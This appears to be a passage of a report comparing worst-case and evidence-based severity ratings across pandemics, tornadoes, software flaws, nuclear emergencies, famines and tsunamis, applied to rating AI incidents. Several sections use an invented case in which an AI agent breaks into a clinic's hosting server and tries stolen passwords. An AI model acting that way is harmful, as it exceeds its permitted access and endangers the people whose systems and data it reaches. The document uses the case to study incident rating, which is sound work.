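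- Policy measures then hold infections roughly level until the end of October.
- Infections double every two weeks in November.
- From December to March, people have half their normal contacts outside the home, but schools stay open.

Three groups modelled the result. SPI-M-O chose Imperial College London's model because it was the most pessimistic about whether the December measures would work. That model gave another 65,000 deaths, by coincidence the same number as in 2009, and 350,000 hospital admissions. Warwick University's model gave a similar total, about 63,000 deaths, but a different course for the epidemic.

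The scenario assumed that the government would act in mid-September, so it was less pessimistic than it looked: a later response would lead to something worse. The modellers listed a "delayed / insufficiently stringent policy response" among the alternatives and called a scenario worse than the agreed one "a realistic possibility". British government analysts normally use that phrase for a probability of about 40% to 50%. If the modellers used it that way, they saw a nearly even chance of an outcome worse than the agreed "worst case".

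They also said they had attached no likelihood to the scenario. A reader who saw only the scenario's name could not have known that its modellers thought it might well be exceeded.

Infections did not level off in September. SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2020), dated 23 September, warned that the epidemic was close to breaching the scenario. The modellers thought infections and admissions would probably exceed it unless the measures announced the day before stopped the growth. Government slides released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) explicitly stated the same assumption, that decisive action had to happen "now".

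Two weeks later, infections and hospital admissions had both passed the scenario. On 7 October SPI-M-O estimated 27,000 to 57,000 new infections a day in England, between two and almost five times the 12,000 to 13,000 in the scenario. A survey by the Office for National Statistics gave a lower estimate of 17,200 a day for the previous week, but even the bottom of its range, 13,800, was above the scenario.

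SAGE discussed the breach the next day and, according to the minutes of the *Sixty-first SAGE meeting on Covid-19* (2020), set an action to work out how to update the scenario. This suggests that officials had no procedure ready for replacing a worst case that had become too mild. By 14 October, the estimate was 43,000 to 74,000 infections a day, according to City AM's *Covid-19 now spreading faster than worst case scenario, Sage warns*. SPI-M-O reported that by 21 October deaths in England had also exceeded the scenario.

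A reasonable worst case is therefore not an upper bound. Anyone who treats it as one may be reassured at the wrong time, as on 23 September, when an epidemic just below the line still seemed to be within the plan. The line could have been a useful trigger if officials had agreed in July what they would do if infections approached it. Instead, England's second lockdown began on 5 November, six weeks after the modellers' warning. Hallett concluded that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in September could have made the November one shorter and less severe, and might conceivably have avoided it.

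For a live AI incident, the equivalent precaution is to rate the incident again when an assumption about the response fails. If the clinic's staff choose Level 3 because the hosting firm has promised to change its passwords by midnight, and the firm doesn't do so, the staff should replace that rating before morning.

### Judging the ratings fairly

Hindsight makes all these decisions look easier than they were. NISA did not have the April release estimates in March. Early reports from Mexico in 2009 were worrying, and British planners had spent years preparing for a much deadlier bird flu. Hine wrote that she had a responsibility to use hindsight "sparingly".

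It is fairer to judge raters by whether they could have done better with what they knew at the time. NISA could have added "at least" to its Level 5 rating. In July 2009 officials already had a more likely range for the fatality rate, 0.1% to 0.2%, and could have given it as much prominence as the 0.35% figure. The autumn 2020 scenario does worst by this standard, because its modellers had described its main weakness two months before infections exceeded the scenario.

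A worst case set at the 95th percentile should be too high 19 times in 20, so even a large overestimate does not prove that the rule is bad. Swine flu could have been one of the 19. The size of the gap is harder to explain. If 65,000 deaths was the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution and 457 was the median, the log-standard deviation would have to be about 3, higher even than the 2 in the earlier example. It seems more likely that the outcome was unusually mild, or that 65,000 deaths had much less than a 5% chance because the figure combined two extreme inputs.

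Three cases also cannot show how often either rule fails. Nuclear authorities may have issued hundreds of provisional ratings that they never needed to raise, and few people would remember them. The same is true of worst-case estimates that turned out to be about right. To compare the two rules, a researcher would need a set of events chosen before anyone knew how they ended, with the early rating and the final outcome recorded for each.

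## Studies of many ratings and warnings

Researchers have compared official ratings with other evidence for large numbers of tornadoes and software flaws, including those too unremarkable to become case histories. American meteorologists rate a tornado by the damage it left, much as the confirmed-evidence rule would, and security analysts score a software flaw by its reasonable worst case. Neither group rates emergencies as they unfold, so their records are better evidence of how inaccurate ratings under each rule can be than of how quickly raters correct them. Other researchers have studied whether people stop responding to warnings after too many false alarms.

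### Tornadoes rated by their damage

People can rarely measure the wind inside a tornado, so survey teams inspect the damage afterwards and estimate how strong a gust would have caused it, allowing for how well each building was constructed. The US National Weather Service (NWS) then rates the tornado from EF-0 to EF-5 on the Enhanced Fujita scale, based on the worst damage. According to *Tornado Intensity Estimated from Damage Path Dimensions*, EF-1 damage corresponds to winds of 38 to 49 metres per second, and EF-4 damage to winds of 75 to 89.

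In *Supercell tornadoes are much stronger and wider than damage-based ratings indicate*, Wurman, Kosiba and colleagues (2021) checked these ratings against radar measurements. Between 1995 and 2006, crews drove truck-mounted radars close to storms on the US Plains and mapped the winds in 120 tornadoes. All of them came from supercells, the rotating thunderstorms that produce the strongest tornadoes. The researchers could confidently match 82 of them to an official rating.

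On average, the official rating was 1.5 categories lower than the radar winds implied. It was at least one category too low for 77% of the tornadoes and at least three too low for 23%, but too high for only about 6%. The average gap was 1.2 categories for the 45 tornadoes that officials had rated EF-1 or higher, so it must have been nearly two for the 37 rated EF-0. Part of that larger gap comes from the scale itself, because a rating in the lowest category can be too low but never too high. Officials also gave EF-0 by default to some rural tornadoes that nobody had surveyed, so the category includes unexamined tornadoes as well as weak ones.

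Tornadoes over open land get low ratings because there is little for them to damage. A weak barn may collapse in a moderate wind, and its ruins can't show whether the wind was much stronger. Only well-engineered buildings provide evidence of the highest speeds, and most tornadoes never damage one. A small tornado that crossed rural Nebraska on 22 May 2004 is officially rated EF-0, although radar showed winds of about 82 metres per second, which is EF-4 strength.

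The radar crews chased the most promising storms, so violent tornadoes made up a larger share of their sample than usual. Officials rated 7% of the matched tornadoes EF-4 or EF-5, against 1% of all tornadoes in the same region and months. This doesn't explain the gap, because both ratings cover the same 82 tornadoes. Radar may also pick up gusts of less than a second, which could be too short to cause the damage the scale associates with their speed. But the crews sometimes missed a tornado's strongest moment, and officials had already used the radar data for a few of their ratings. Both would make the gap look smaller than it was. Wurman and colleagues expect less under-rating in areas such as the Southeast, where tornadoes hit more buildings.

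An EF-0 rating is about right as a description of the harm the Nebraska tornado did, since the tornado crossed land with almost nothing on it, but the rating is badly wrong for an engineer deciding how strong buildings should be. The radar data suggest that about 20% of supercell tornadoes could cause EF-4 or EF-5 damage if they hit a town.

AI incidents can be under-rated for the same two reasons. If an agent breaks into an empty server, a low rating accurately reflects the harm done, but the same agent might do great damage elsewhere. In the invented clinic case, serious harm may already have happened without leaving a record, so a rating under the confirmed-evidence rule could understate the harm done.

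Japan's regulator corrected its rating of Fukushima after a month, but the tornado ratings that are too low will stay too low, because nobody will find new evidence in a Nebraska field. Adding 1.5 categories to every rating would not fix the record, because it would make accurate ratings too high and still leave almost a quarter of the tornadoes rated at least 1.5 categories too low. A company with poor logs could likewise build up a record of incidents rated too mild, which no later investigation would correct.

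### Software flaws scored by their worst case

Security teams commonly rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. In FIRST's current specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the Base Score reflects a flaw's unchanging technical characteristics and "assumes the reasonable worst-case impact" across the places where people use the software. The earlier *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* contains nearly identical wording.

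FIRST intends the Base Score as a starting point. Under its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, the software's vendor scores a worst case with no defences in place, and each organisation that uses the software should then adjust the score for current threats and its own systems.

The US standards institute, NIST, runs a national database of software flaws. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 "High" and scores of 9.0 or higher "Critical". If a vendor announces a flaw but withholds the details, analysts assume the worst case for whatever is missing. Missing evidence therefore raises a software flaw's score, whereas it lowers a tornado's rating. A vendor can often lower a flaw's score by publishing details, but a company whose AI incidents are rated on confirmed evidence may benefit from keeping poor records.

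To see how well CVSS scores match what attackers do, researchers compare them with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs. EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and it updates the estimate daily. Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits* explains the two main measures for judging a rule about which flaws to fix first:

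- Coverage is the share of all exploited flaws that the rule selects.
- Efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers actually exploited.

Roytman and Jacobs (2019) calculated efficiency and coverage for CVSS in *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System*. In their data, about 72,000 flaws scored at least 4, the bottom of the medium range. About 35,000 of these scored 7 or more, and about 11,000 scored 9 or more. A security team that fixed everything scoring 7 or more would have had an efficiency of about 5–7%, meaning that attackers had exploited only about one in 17 of the flaws it fixed. Its coverage would have been about 45–65%, leaving roughly half of the exploited flaws open.

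Taking the middle of each range gives about 3,800 exploited flaws, or around 5% of the 72,000. Picking 35,000 flaws at random would have given an expected coverage of 49%, so a score of 7 or more was little better than chance at predicting which flaws attackers would use.

A rule based on predicted exploitation did much better. Under version 2 of EPSS, released in 2022, a team that fixed every flaw with a predicted probability of 14.9% or more would fix 47 of every 1,000, with an efficiency of 42.9% and coverage of 50.9%. A CVSS-based rule with similar coverage would have the team fix 253, more than five times as many. The EPSS figures imply that attackers had exploited about 40 flaws in every 1,000, close to the share in the 2019 data.

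All these figures come from before AI models were finding software flaws in large numbers, which could have changed the share of flaws that are exploited in either direction. If AI tools report many flaws that attackers ignore, the share falls, even if every score is as accurate as before. If the tools also make working attacks easier to write, the share rises.

Coverage and efficiency figures do not measure damage, so they do not show that CVSS overstates the severity of 19 flaws out of 20. Severity is different from likelihood of exploitation, and a flaw that nobody exploits could still do great harm if someone did. Some high-scoring flaws may have escaped exploitation because security teams fixed them first. A fair test of inflation would compare the scores of only the exploited flaws with the damage that followed.

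Inflation does occur when people treat the score as an order of priority. *Assessing Vulnerability Risks*, guidance from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, gives the example of a flaw that scores 9.8 but has a 0.08% chance of exploitation within 30 days. Another flaw scores 7.4 but has a 1% chance, about 12 times as high. A team that used CVSS alone would fix the 9.8 first. It would also treat all 11,000 flaws that score above 9 as top priorities, so "critical" would not help much in deciding where to start.

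Even specialists make this mistake. Empirical Security's *EPSS*, a comparison of versions 3 and 4, remarks that many practitioners expect CVSS to correlate with exploitation, although the CVSS documentation clearly states that it measures technical severity. The public made a similar mistake with the swine flu planning figure in 2009.

### Four studies of false alarms

Roughly three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. This share, which meteorologists call the false-alarm ratio, varies from place to place, so researchers can check whether people respond less where it is high.

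*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) examined deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 using regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%. The effect persisted when Simmons and Sutter measured the ratio over different areas and periods.

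These are large effects on the outcome that matters most. But casualty records don't show what the victims did when they heard the warning, so they are only indirect evidence that people ignored warnings. Places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that the regression could not control for.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people between 2008 and 2010, within a few weeks of 17 weather events, and asked what they had done. They compared the answers with each county's false-alarm ratio over the previous three years. The odds of taking any protective action were about 2% lower for each additional percentage point in the ratio, or about 18% lower for ten points. If 80% of people would act at one ratio, about 77% would act at a ratio ten points higher. The effect on taking shelter was stronger.

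Only 11% of the sampled households took part, and women, white people and those over 65 were over-represented. More seriously, 17 events provide at most 17 different county ratios, however many people respond. Something else about those counties or storms could have produced the pattern. Some events were tornadoes of EF-3 or EF-4 strength and two were false alarms, which probably affected how many people took shelter. Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution" in interpreting the result.

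Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such pattern in four online surveys of 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states. Neither the actual county ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people reported taking action after an alert. Their estimates are consistent with anything from a 6% fall to a 15% rise in the odds of acting for each ten-point increase in the ratio. That range excludes the 18% fall in the telephone survey, so the results conflict, unless the small number of counties made the telephone result much less certain than it looked.

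People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to act. Each extra percentage point in the false alarm ratio they perceived was associated with about 1% higher odds of acting.

An experiment can avoid differences between counties. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), 354 students each played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000. By the cost–loss rule, salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most of the students received advice from a computer aid, and the researchers varied the chance of freezing at which the aid recommended salt.

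| Aid recommends salt from | Nights it recommends salt | False alarms | Freezing nights it misses | Cost of always following it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

Following the aid was the cheapest of the four policies, although nearly two in three of its recommendations were false alarms even at the best threshold. Judging the aid by that figure alone would have understated its value.

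Students made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low. Reducing the rate slightly, by raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, made no significant difference to how well they followed the advice, but they followed it significantly better when told the chance of freezing. On a measure where 1.00 means the advice had no influence, students scored 1.11 with the 20% threshold, 1.10 with the 30% threshold, and 1.20 with the 20% threshold and a stated probability. Stating the probability also reduced the average expected cost of their decisions from about $1,050 a night to $991, where the lowest possible was $920.

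According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, LeClerc and Joslyn regarded this as the first controlled evidence of a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions, and described the effect as moderate. Roulston and Smith had suggested that forecasters could increase compliance by raising their warning threshold. The experiment provides little support for that idea, at least for a small change. But its false-alarm rates ranged only from 53% to 68%, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a larger reduction, such as from 75% to 25%.

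### Why the results disagree

| | How the study measured false alarms | How it measured the response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Actual local ratio | Deaths and injuries | More casualties where the ratio is higher |
| Trainor and colleagues | Actual and perceived ratio | Reported action after a recent event | Less action with a higher actual ratio; no effect of the perceived ratio |
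| Lim and colleagues | Actual and perceived ratio | Reported action after an alert | No effect of the actual ratio; slightly more action with a higher perceived ratio |
| LeClerc and Joslyn | Rate set by the researchers | Choices in a game with small cash prizes | Worse decisions at both extremes; little effect of a small change |

Some of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers counted as a response. Lim and colleagues counted going to a safe place or collecting supplies as action, however long the person took to start. But casualties depend partly on speed. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, Washington, where an evacuation siren had repeatedly gone off by mistake. A resident told Nautilus that if it had sounded that day, she would have waited to find out whether the danger was real. Someone who waits ten minutes before taking shelter can truthfully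 report having acted, but may be too late.

Answers in the southeastern surveys fit this explanation. After a false alarm, 58% of people said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 55% said they would be more likely to look for more information before deciding whether to act. If many people did both, false alarms could cause deaths by delaying people's response, without reducing the number who report taking action. This is only a guess, because none of the four studies measured delay in a real emergency.

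Actual and perceived false alarm ratios were also almost unrelated. In the telephone survey, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although the true ratio was above 50% in most areas. In the southeastern surveys, people guessed 39% on average when the true figure was about 87%, and their guesses did not correlate with the ratio in their own county. The NWS doesn't tell the public when a warning has turned out false, so people have to work it out from their own experience.

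People also disagree about what a false alarm is. Of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed, 41% described a reasonable warning about an event that then didn't happen, 35% described a warning that nobody should have issued, and 7% described a siren test or malfunction. Two neighbours who received the same warnings could therefore honestly report very different numbers of false alarms.

This confusion may explain why people who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to act. People who pay close attention to warnings have more chances both to notice false alarms and to take shelter. However, Lim and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Jauernic and van den Broeke in which people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

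The effect of the actual ratio is harder to explain. If people don't know how common false alarms are, it is odd that they respond to the ratio. Their experience of false alarms may affect their behaviour even if they can't estimate the ratio. Or the ratio may be correlated with some other feature of a county that affects behaviour.

Stating probabilities changes what counts as a mistake. Tornado warnings in these studies were either on or off, so the forecaster looked wrong when no tornado followed a warning. A forecast that gives a 30% chance of freezing already allows for no freeze on seven nights in ten. Students who saw probabilities could also tell a recommendation based on a 21% chance from one based on 50%, and decide for themselves.

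Showing people a low probability can discourage them from acting when they should. In an earlier version of the salting game, salting was the cheaper choice once the chance of freezing reached 17%. Yet when the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw it salted less often than those who didn't. They apparently thought such numbers too small to act on. A hosting firm told of "a 10% chance of Level 4" might make the same mistake, so it also needs advice on what to do.

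The studies suggest that false alarms reduce response, but probably by less than the fable implies. The casualty study measures the most important outcome, and the experiment provides the best evidence of cause. The southeastern surveys give good reason to doubt that people simply stop listening.

The threshold for a high rating depends on how much each false alarm reduces response. The earlier calculation assumed a drop of five percentage points per false alarm, which raised the threshold from 4.8% to 9.1%. The telephone survey's estimate implies a smaller drop. If a county has had ten warnings, seven of them false, another false alarm raises its false alarm ratio from 70% to 72.7%. A response rate of 80% would then fall by about 0.9 points, and the threshold would rise only to about 5.6%.

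### The price of fewer false alarms

Reducing false alarms usually means missing more real events. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that after a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the National Weather Service found that many residents had become complacent about sirens, and it started to pay more attention to false alarms. By 2015 the national false-alarm ratio had fallen from 73% to 70%, but the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about had fallen from 75% to 58%.

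If each tornado they warned about counts as one correct warning, the figures for every 100 tornadoes are:

| Year | Warned about | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 75 | 25 | About 203 |
| 2015 | 58 | 42 | About 135 |

Forecasters avoided about 68 false alarms but missed 17 more tornadoes, or four false alarms avoided for each additional miss. By the threshold formula, this was worthwhile only if missing a tornado does less than four times as much harm as a false alarm. That seems unlikely for an average tornado, though an emergency manager quoted in the article said that not all of the missed storms were cause for concern.

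Forecasters also changed their behaviour more than the small change in the ratio suggests. False alarms fell by a third, but correct warnings fell too, so the share of warnings that were false hardly changed. Anyone who monitors AI incident ratings by the percentage of high ratings that staff later lower could miss a similar change. To detect it, they would also need to count the severe incidents that staff first rated low.

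Forecasters have also reduced the time lost to false alarms by warning fewer people at once, without raising their threshold for issuing a warning. Until October 2007, the NWS warned whole counties, most of which were far larger than the area a tornado could damage. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that between 1996 and 2004 Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings, worth $2.7 billion. Drawing warnings around the storm instead was expected to shrink the warned area by 70–75% and save over 160 million of those hours.

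In the clinic case, the company could similarly send its Level 4 rating only to the hosting firm and the 41 clinics at first, so that a false alarm would do little harm.

### Expert readers of AI incident ratings

The people who act on an AI incident rating may be a few dozen engineers, regulators and officials. Nobody in the tornado studies was in their position, and the students in the experiment made decisions in a game.

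The finding that people have little idea of the false-alarm ratio probably does not apply to regulators. A regulator that receives a Level 4 rating will usually learn by the following week whether it was justified, and can keep a record. It will notice if a particular company's ratings are usually too high, whereas residents of an Alabama county may not notice how often their warnings are false alarms. The cry-wolf effect could therefore be stronger among experts than among the public, and it might be a sensible response to an unreliable rater.

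Experts can also ask why a rating was wrong. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) advises agencies to be transparent because this can reduce scepticism and increase trust in both the message and its source. A company with a few dozen readers can explain each lowered rating to them, which is harder to do for everyone who heard a siren. If the staff tell the hosting firm which logs were missing and what the recovered logs showed, the firm can judge whether Level 4 was reasonable on Monday night.

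Stating probabilities seems likely to help in rating AI incidents too, but a probability helps only if it is reasonably accurate. The students' forecasts were based on real weather data, and a rater of a new kind of AI incident has no comparable record.

The tornado ratings are relevant whatever the reader's expertise, because the error arises before anyone reads them. Even an experienced regulator cannot recover information that an AI company never logged. The CVSS evidence is also close to the AI case, because security professionals read CVSS scores and some of them will also handle AI incidents. It suggests that expertise does not prevent readers from mistaking a worst-case score for a forecast.

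The comparison is weakest in the number of events. Forecasters issue enough tornado warnings to calculate a ratio for most counties, and security researchers can study tens of thousands of flaws. A regulator might see three Level 4 ratings in a year, one of which proves correct. If each rating had a 50% chance of being correct, that result would occur about 38% of the time. If each had only a 10% chance, it would still occur about 24% of the time. A year of records would therefore give the regulator very little evidence about which of these two rates was closer to the truth.

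## Systems that report confirmed and possible severity separately

Some authorities issue two ratings instead of choosing between the confirmed-evidence rule and the worst-case rule to set a single one. US nuclear plants use one scale for emergency action and another for informing the public. Famine analysts have different labels for a famine they have established and one they fear. Japan's tsunami forecasters can start with a worst-case estimate and replace it about 15 minutes later with one based on measurements.

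### Nuclear emergency classes

Staff at a US nuclear plant put an event in one of four emergency classes while it is still going on. The NRC's *Emergency Classification* defines the classes by "potential or actual effects", so staff can declare even the highest one before any radioactive material has escaped. The lowest, the notification of unusual event, mainly ensures that staff are ready. The table gives one trigger for each of the other three, all involving the pool that stores used fuel.

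| Class | Definition, in short | Example of a trigger | What the declaration sets off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Events have substantially degraded plant safety, or could | A significant fall in the water above the fuel, or damage to the fuel | Emergency staff stand ready; outside authorities get current information |
| Site area emergency | Events have caused major failures of functions that protect the public, or likely will | Water at the pool's Level 3 mark | Monitoring teams go out; people needed for an evacuation are at their posts |
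| General emergency | Events have caused substantial core damage, or shortly will, and could lead to an uncontrolled release | Water below the Level 3 mark for 60 minutes or longer | Protective actions for the public that officials chose in advance |

The triggers come from guidance by the industry body NEI (2024). Their wording matches that of the previous edition, which the NRC endorsed. "Level 3" here is a mark on the pool's gauges, roughly where the water barely covers the fuel, and is unrelated to INES Level 3.

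Engineers estimate the chance of a disaster beforehand, when they decide which readings belong to which emergency class. Control room staff only have to compare readings with a list, so they can meet a tight deadline. At ANO, a nuclear plant in Arkansas, staff must classify an emergency within 15 minutes of recognising the conditions for it. The deadline also limits what evidence they can use. NEI dropped a trigger based on samples of contaminated water, partly because collecting and analysing them could take several hours.

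The definitions require more certainty for higher classes, moving from "could" to "likely will" to "shortly will". This fits the threshold formula, in which each boundary has its own cut-off. Mistakes do more harm at higher classes, since a false general emergency may force people from their homes while a false alert wastes some staff time.

The two scales can rate the same event very differently, and only the emergency class leads to protective action. Staff can declare a general emergency if they calculate that someone at a reference point near the plant would receive more than 10 millisieverts. On INES, an event in which one member of the public actually received 10 millisieverts would be Level 2. When the invented reactor loses all cooling at noon, its INES rating could be no higher than Level 3, but plant staff could declare a general emergency within minutes if core damage was about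 to follow.

The industry can also revise the trigger list between emergencies to counter inflated ratings. In 2024 NEI deleted a trigger for small releases because the risk was too low to justify declaring an emergency. It also lowered the rating for high radiation that blocks access to equipment from alert to unusual event, citing operating experience. Companies that rate AI incidents could keep a similar list, but they have far less experience to guide revisions.

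### Separate labels for famine

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a five-phase scale of hunger run by a partnership of UN agencies, charities and other bodies. Its current rules are in the IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021). Phase 5, the highest, is famine, and a fact sheet from the IPC (2024) gives three thresholds for it in an area:

- At least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food.
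- At least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished.
- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

Analysts then choose a label according to what they can show.

| Label | What analysts must be able to show |
|---|---|
| Famine with solid evidence | Clear and compelling evidence on all three measures |
| Famine with reasonable evidence | Clear evidence that the area has reached two thresholds, and good grounds for thinking it has probably reached the third |
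| Projected famine | Famine is the most likely outcome in the coming period |
| Risk of famine | Famine is not the most likely outcome, but a worst case has a realistic chance of happening |

The first two labels apply the confirmed-evidence rule with two different standards of proof. "Risk of famine" applies the worst-case rule. *Risk of Famine (IPC Phase 5)* (2025), published by FEWS NET, a famine early warning network in the partnership, describes it as a credible alternative scenario in which famine is the likely outcome. FEWS NET notes that every country faces some risk of famine, however remote, so the label needs a cut-off. The IPC does not put a number on "realistic chance", just as the British definition of a reasonable worst case gives no number.

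The IPC treats a risk of famine as a statement about how things could get worse, not as a classification, and analysts may not publish an estimate of how many people face the risk. A similar rule might have kept the figure of 65,000 possible swine flu deaths out of the headlines in 2009.

Analysts can confirm a famine only once people are already dying at the threshold rate, so confirmation always comes late. In July 2011 analysts classified famine in parts of southern Somalia, affecting about 490,000 people. At the threshold rate, 98 of them would die each day, or about 2,900 in 30 days. The World Peace Foundation (2025) lists another 1.8 million people who were one phase below. The IPC says that action after a declaration is a late response, because many people will have died by then. Preventing a famine therefore requires acting on one of the two lower labels.

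### Gaza and Sudan

Analysts raised and then lowered their famine warning for Gaza before officially confirming a famine on 22 August 2025. According to the World Peace Foundation (2024), they reported a risk of famine for the whole territory in December 2023, projected "imminent famine" in the north in March 2024, and went back to reporting a risk of famine in June.

NYC Food Policy Center's *A Brief History of Famine Declaration, and a Perspective on Gaza* counts 522 days between the first evidence of famine, in March 2024, and that confirmation. Only part of that period was lag, because the March 2024 label was a forecast. The IPC's Famine Review Committee, a group of independent experts who check any finding of famine, places famine conditions in Gaza Governorate in the period from July to mid-August 2025. If those conditions began on 1 July, the lag was 52 days.

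Famine could have started earlier without anyone being able to prove it. According to *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (IPC, 2025), aid organisations planned a household survey during the ceasefire of January to March 2025, but fighting resumed before they could carry it out. The committee had to rely on screenings, in which health workers measure the circumference of children's upper arms. It thought these data probably understated malnutrition, partly because many screenings left out children already receiving treatment.

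Fewer children also count as malnourished by arm measurement than by the usual comparison of weight with height, so the committee used a threshold of 15% instead of 30%. When critics questioned this, the committee replied that in nine surveys from the Middle East, malnutrition was typically 1.9 times as common when measured by weight and height as when measured by arm. At that ratio, 30% on the usual measure corresponds to 15.8% by arm, so 15% is slightly lenient.

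In Sudan, analysts have used every kind of label at once. The committee found famine in the Zamzam camp for displaced people in July 2024, on reasonable evidence. By December, according to the Global Report on Food Crises' *GRFC 2025 September Update* (2025), the committee had confirmed famine in five areas, projected it in five more and identified a risk in another 17. Sudan's government did not endorse the analysis. A single national rating would have been "famine" from July, and would not have shown aid agencies where famine might come next.

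Action Against Hunger reported that by November 2025 famine had been officially confirmed in two regions of Sudan and 20 more areas were at risk. WFP's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026), a joint release by three UN agencies in May, put 19.5 million people, two in five Sudanese, at crisis level or worse. In October, the IPC's *Sudan* (2026) reported a sharp rise in children needing treatment for severe malnutrition in parts of Darfur, including several areas that analysts had labelled at risk in May. This is some evidence that the analysts had identified the right areas.

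The October alert also shows how much evidence the confirmed label requires. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) reported that surveys of two camps in South Darfur found acute malnutrition in 38% and 30.8% of children. Both figures are above the famine threshold, but the alert still warned of a risk of famine. Malnutrition alone is not enough even for "reasonable evidence", which requires clear evidence on two of the three thresholds. A reader who saw only the label would not know that malnutrition in those camps had already passed one of them.

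A warning does not guarantee funding either. In a press release carried by allAfrica (2026), the World Health Organization reported that donors had provided only 23% of the $97.7 million it needed for Sudan.

The Food Security Portal lists four places that faced a risk of famine at some point in 2026: Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and, until April, Gaza. *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase* (Schoenthaler, 2026) reports that on 27 November two UN agencies named Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, northern Nigeria and Yemen as the places under the gravest threat.

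### Were the famine warnings exaggerated?

By October 2024 the IPC had confirmed four famines in 15 years. It had also projected three that it had not confirmed, in Yemen in 2018, Somalia in 2022 and Gaza in 2024, and a critic could call these false alarms. In December 2024, according to the NYC Food Policy Center, the United States pushed to have a famine warning for northern Gaza retracted. Israel has also disputed later findings. *'Severe conditions in Gaza'?* (Halabi, 2026) reports that COGAT, the Israeli military body that oversees aid to Gaza, rejected the IPC's July 2026 analysis, pointing to aid deliveries and alleging flawed methods.

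The committee answers that analysts make projections to prompt action, so a projection should count as "effective, rather than inaccurate" if that action prevents the projected outcome. It describes a cycle in Gaza in which restrictions on supplies worsened malnutrition, an IPC alert or analysis followed, more supplies generally came in, and malnutrition eased slightly until the next restrictions.

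That is a reasonable defence, but on its own it would excuse any warning, because the lack of a famine could always be credited to the warning. To tell a successful warning from an exaggerated one, somebody has to state in advance what the bad outcome depends on and then check whether it changed. For Gaza, the committee names the intensity of the conflict and the volume of supplies. If supplies rose sharply after an alert, the lack of a famine is little evidence that the alert was exaggerated, but if they didn't, it counts against the forecast.

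The same question would arise in the invented clinic case if the hosting firm changed its passwords on Monday night and nothing more happened. The Level 4 rating might have prevented a disaster or might have been needless. If the server logs showed that the agent tried the old password on Tuesday and failed, the warning would have worked.

The committee's record on the confirmed label is easier to defend. It reviewed Gaza five times in two years, using the same 15% threshold each time, and in four of those reviews it did not find malnutrition at the highest phase. If its analysts had been determined to exaggerate, they would have reported that phase sooner.

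A case in Somalia shows how analysts can withdraw a worst case without changing the main rating. The September edition of the IPC's *Somalia* (2026) announced a new risk of famine as El Niño threatened floods. For displaced people around the city of Baidoa, the worst case was severe flooding that would force more people to move. By November the flooding had not happened, and the IPC removed the risk label but left their main rating at Phase 4, "Emergency", through December. Under a single worst-case rating, analysts would have had to lower Baidoa from Phase 5 to Phase 4, which could easily have looked like an improvement for people who were still in an emergency.

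### Japan's first tsunami warnings

Japan's forecasters start with the worst case because they may not be able to reach people again. On 11 March 2011, the Japan Meteorological Agency warned of a tsunami about three minutes after the earthquake that disabled the Fukushima reactors. The agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) describes how its forecasts of wave height increased.

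| Forecast at | Miyagi | Iwate | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:50 | 6 m | 3 m | 3 m |
| 15:14 | Over 10 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| 15:31 | Over 10 m | Over 10 m | Over 10 m |

Surveyors later found marks up to 16 metres high at Ofunato in Iwate, more than five times the first forecast for that prefecture.

The first forecast was too low because the agency had estimated the earthquake's magnitude at 7.9, and the final figure was 9.0. Its quick method uses seismic waves with periods of up to about five seconds, which are almost the same size in a huge earthquake as in a large one. The method therefore underestimates the largest earthquakes, much as damage surveys can underestimate a tornado that crosses open country. The estimate also matched what researchers expected in that region, so forecasters had no obvious reason to doubt it.

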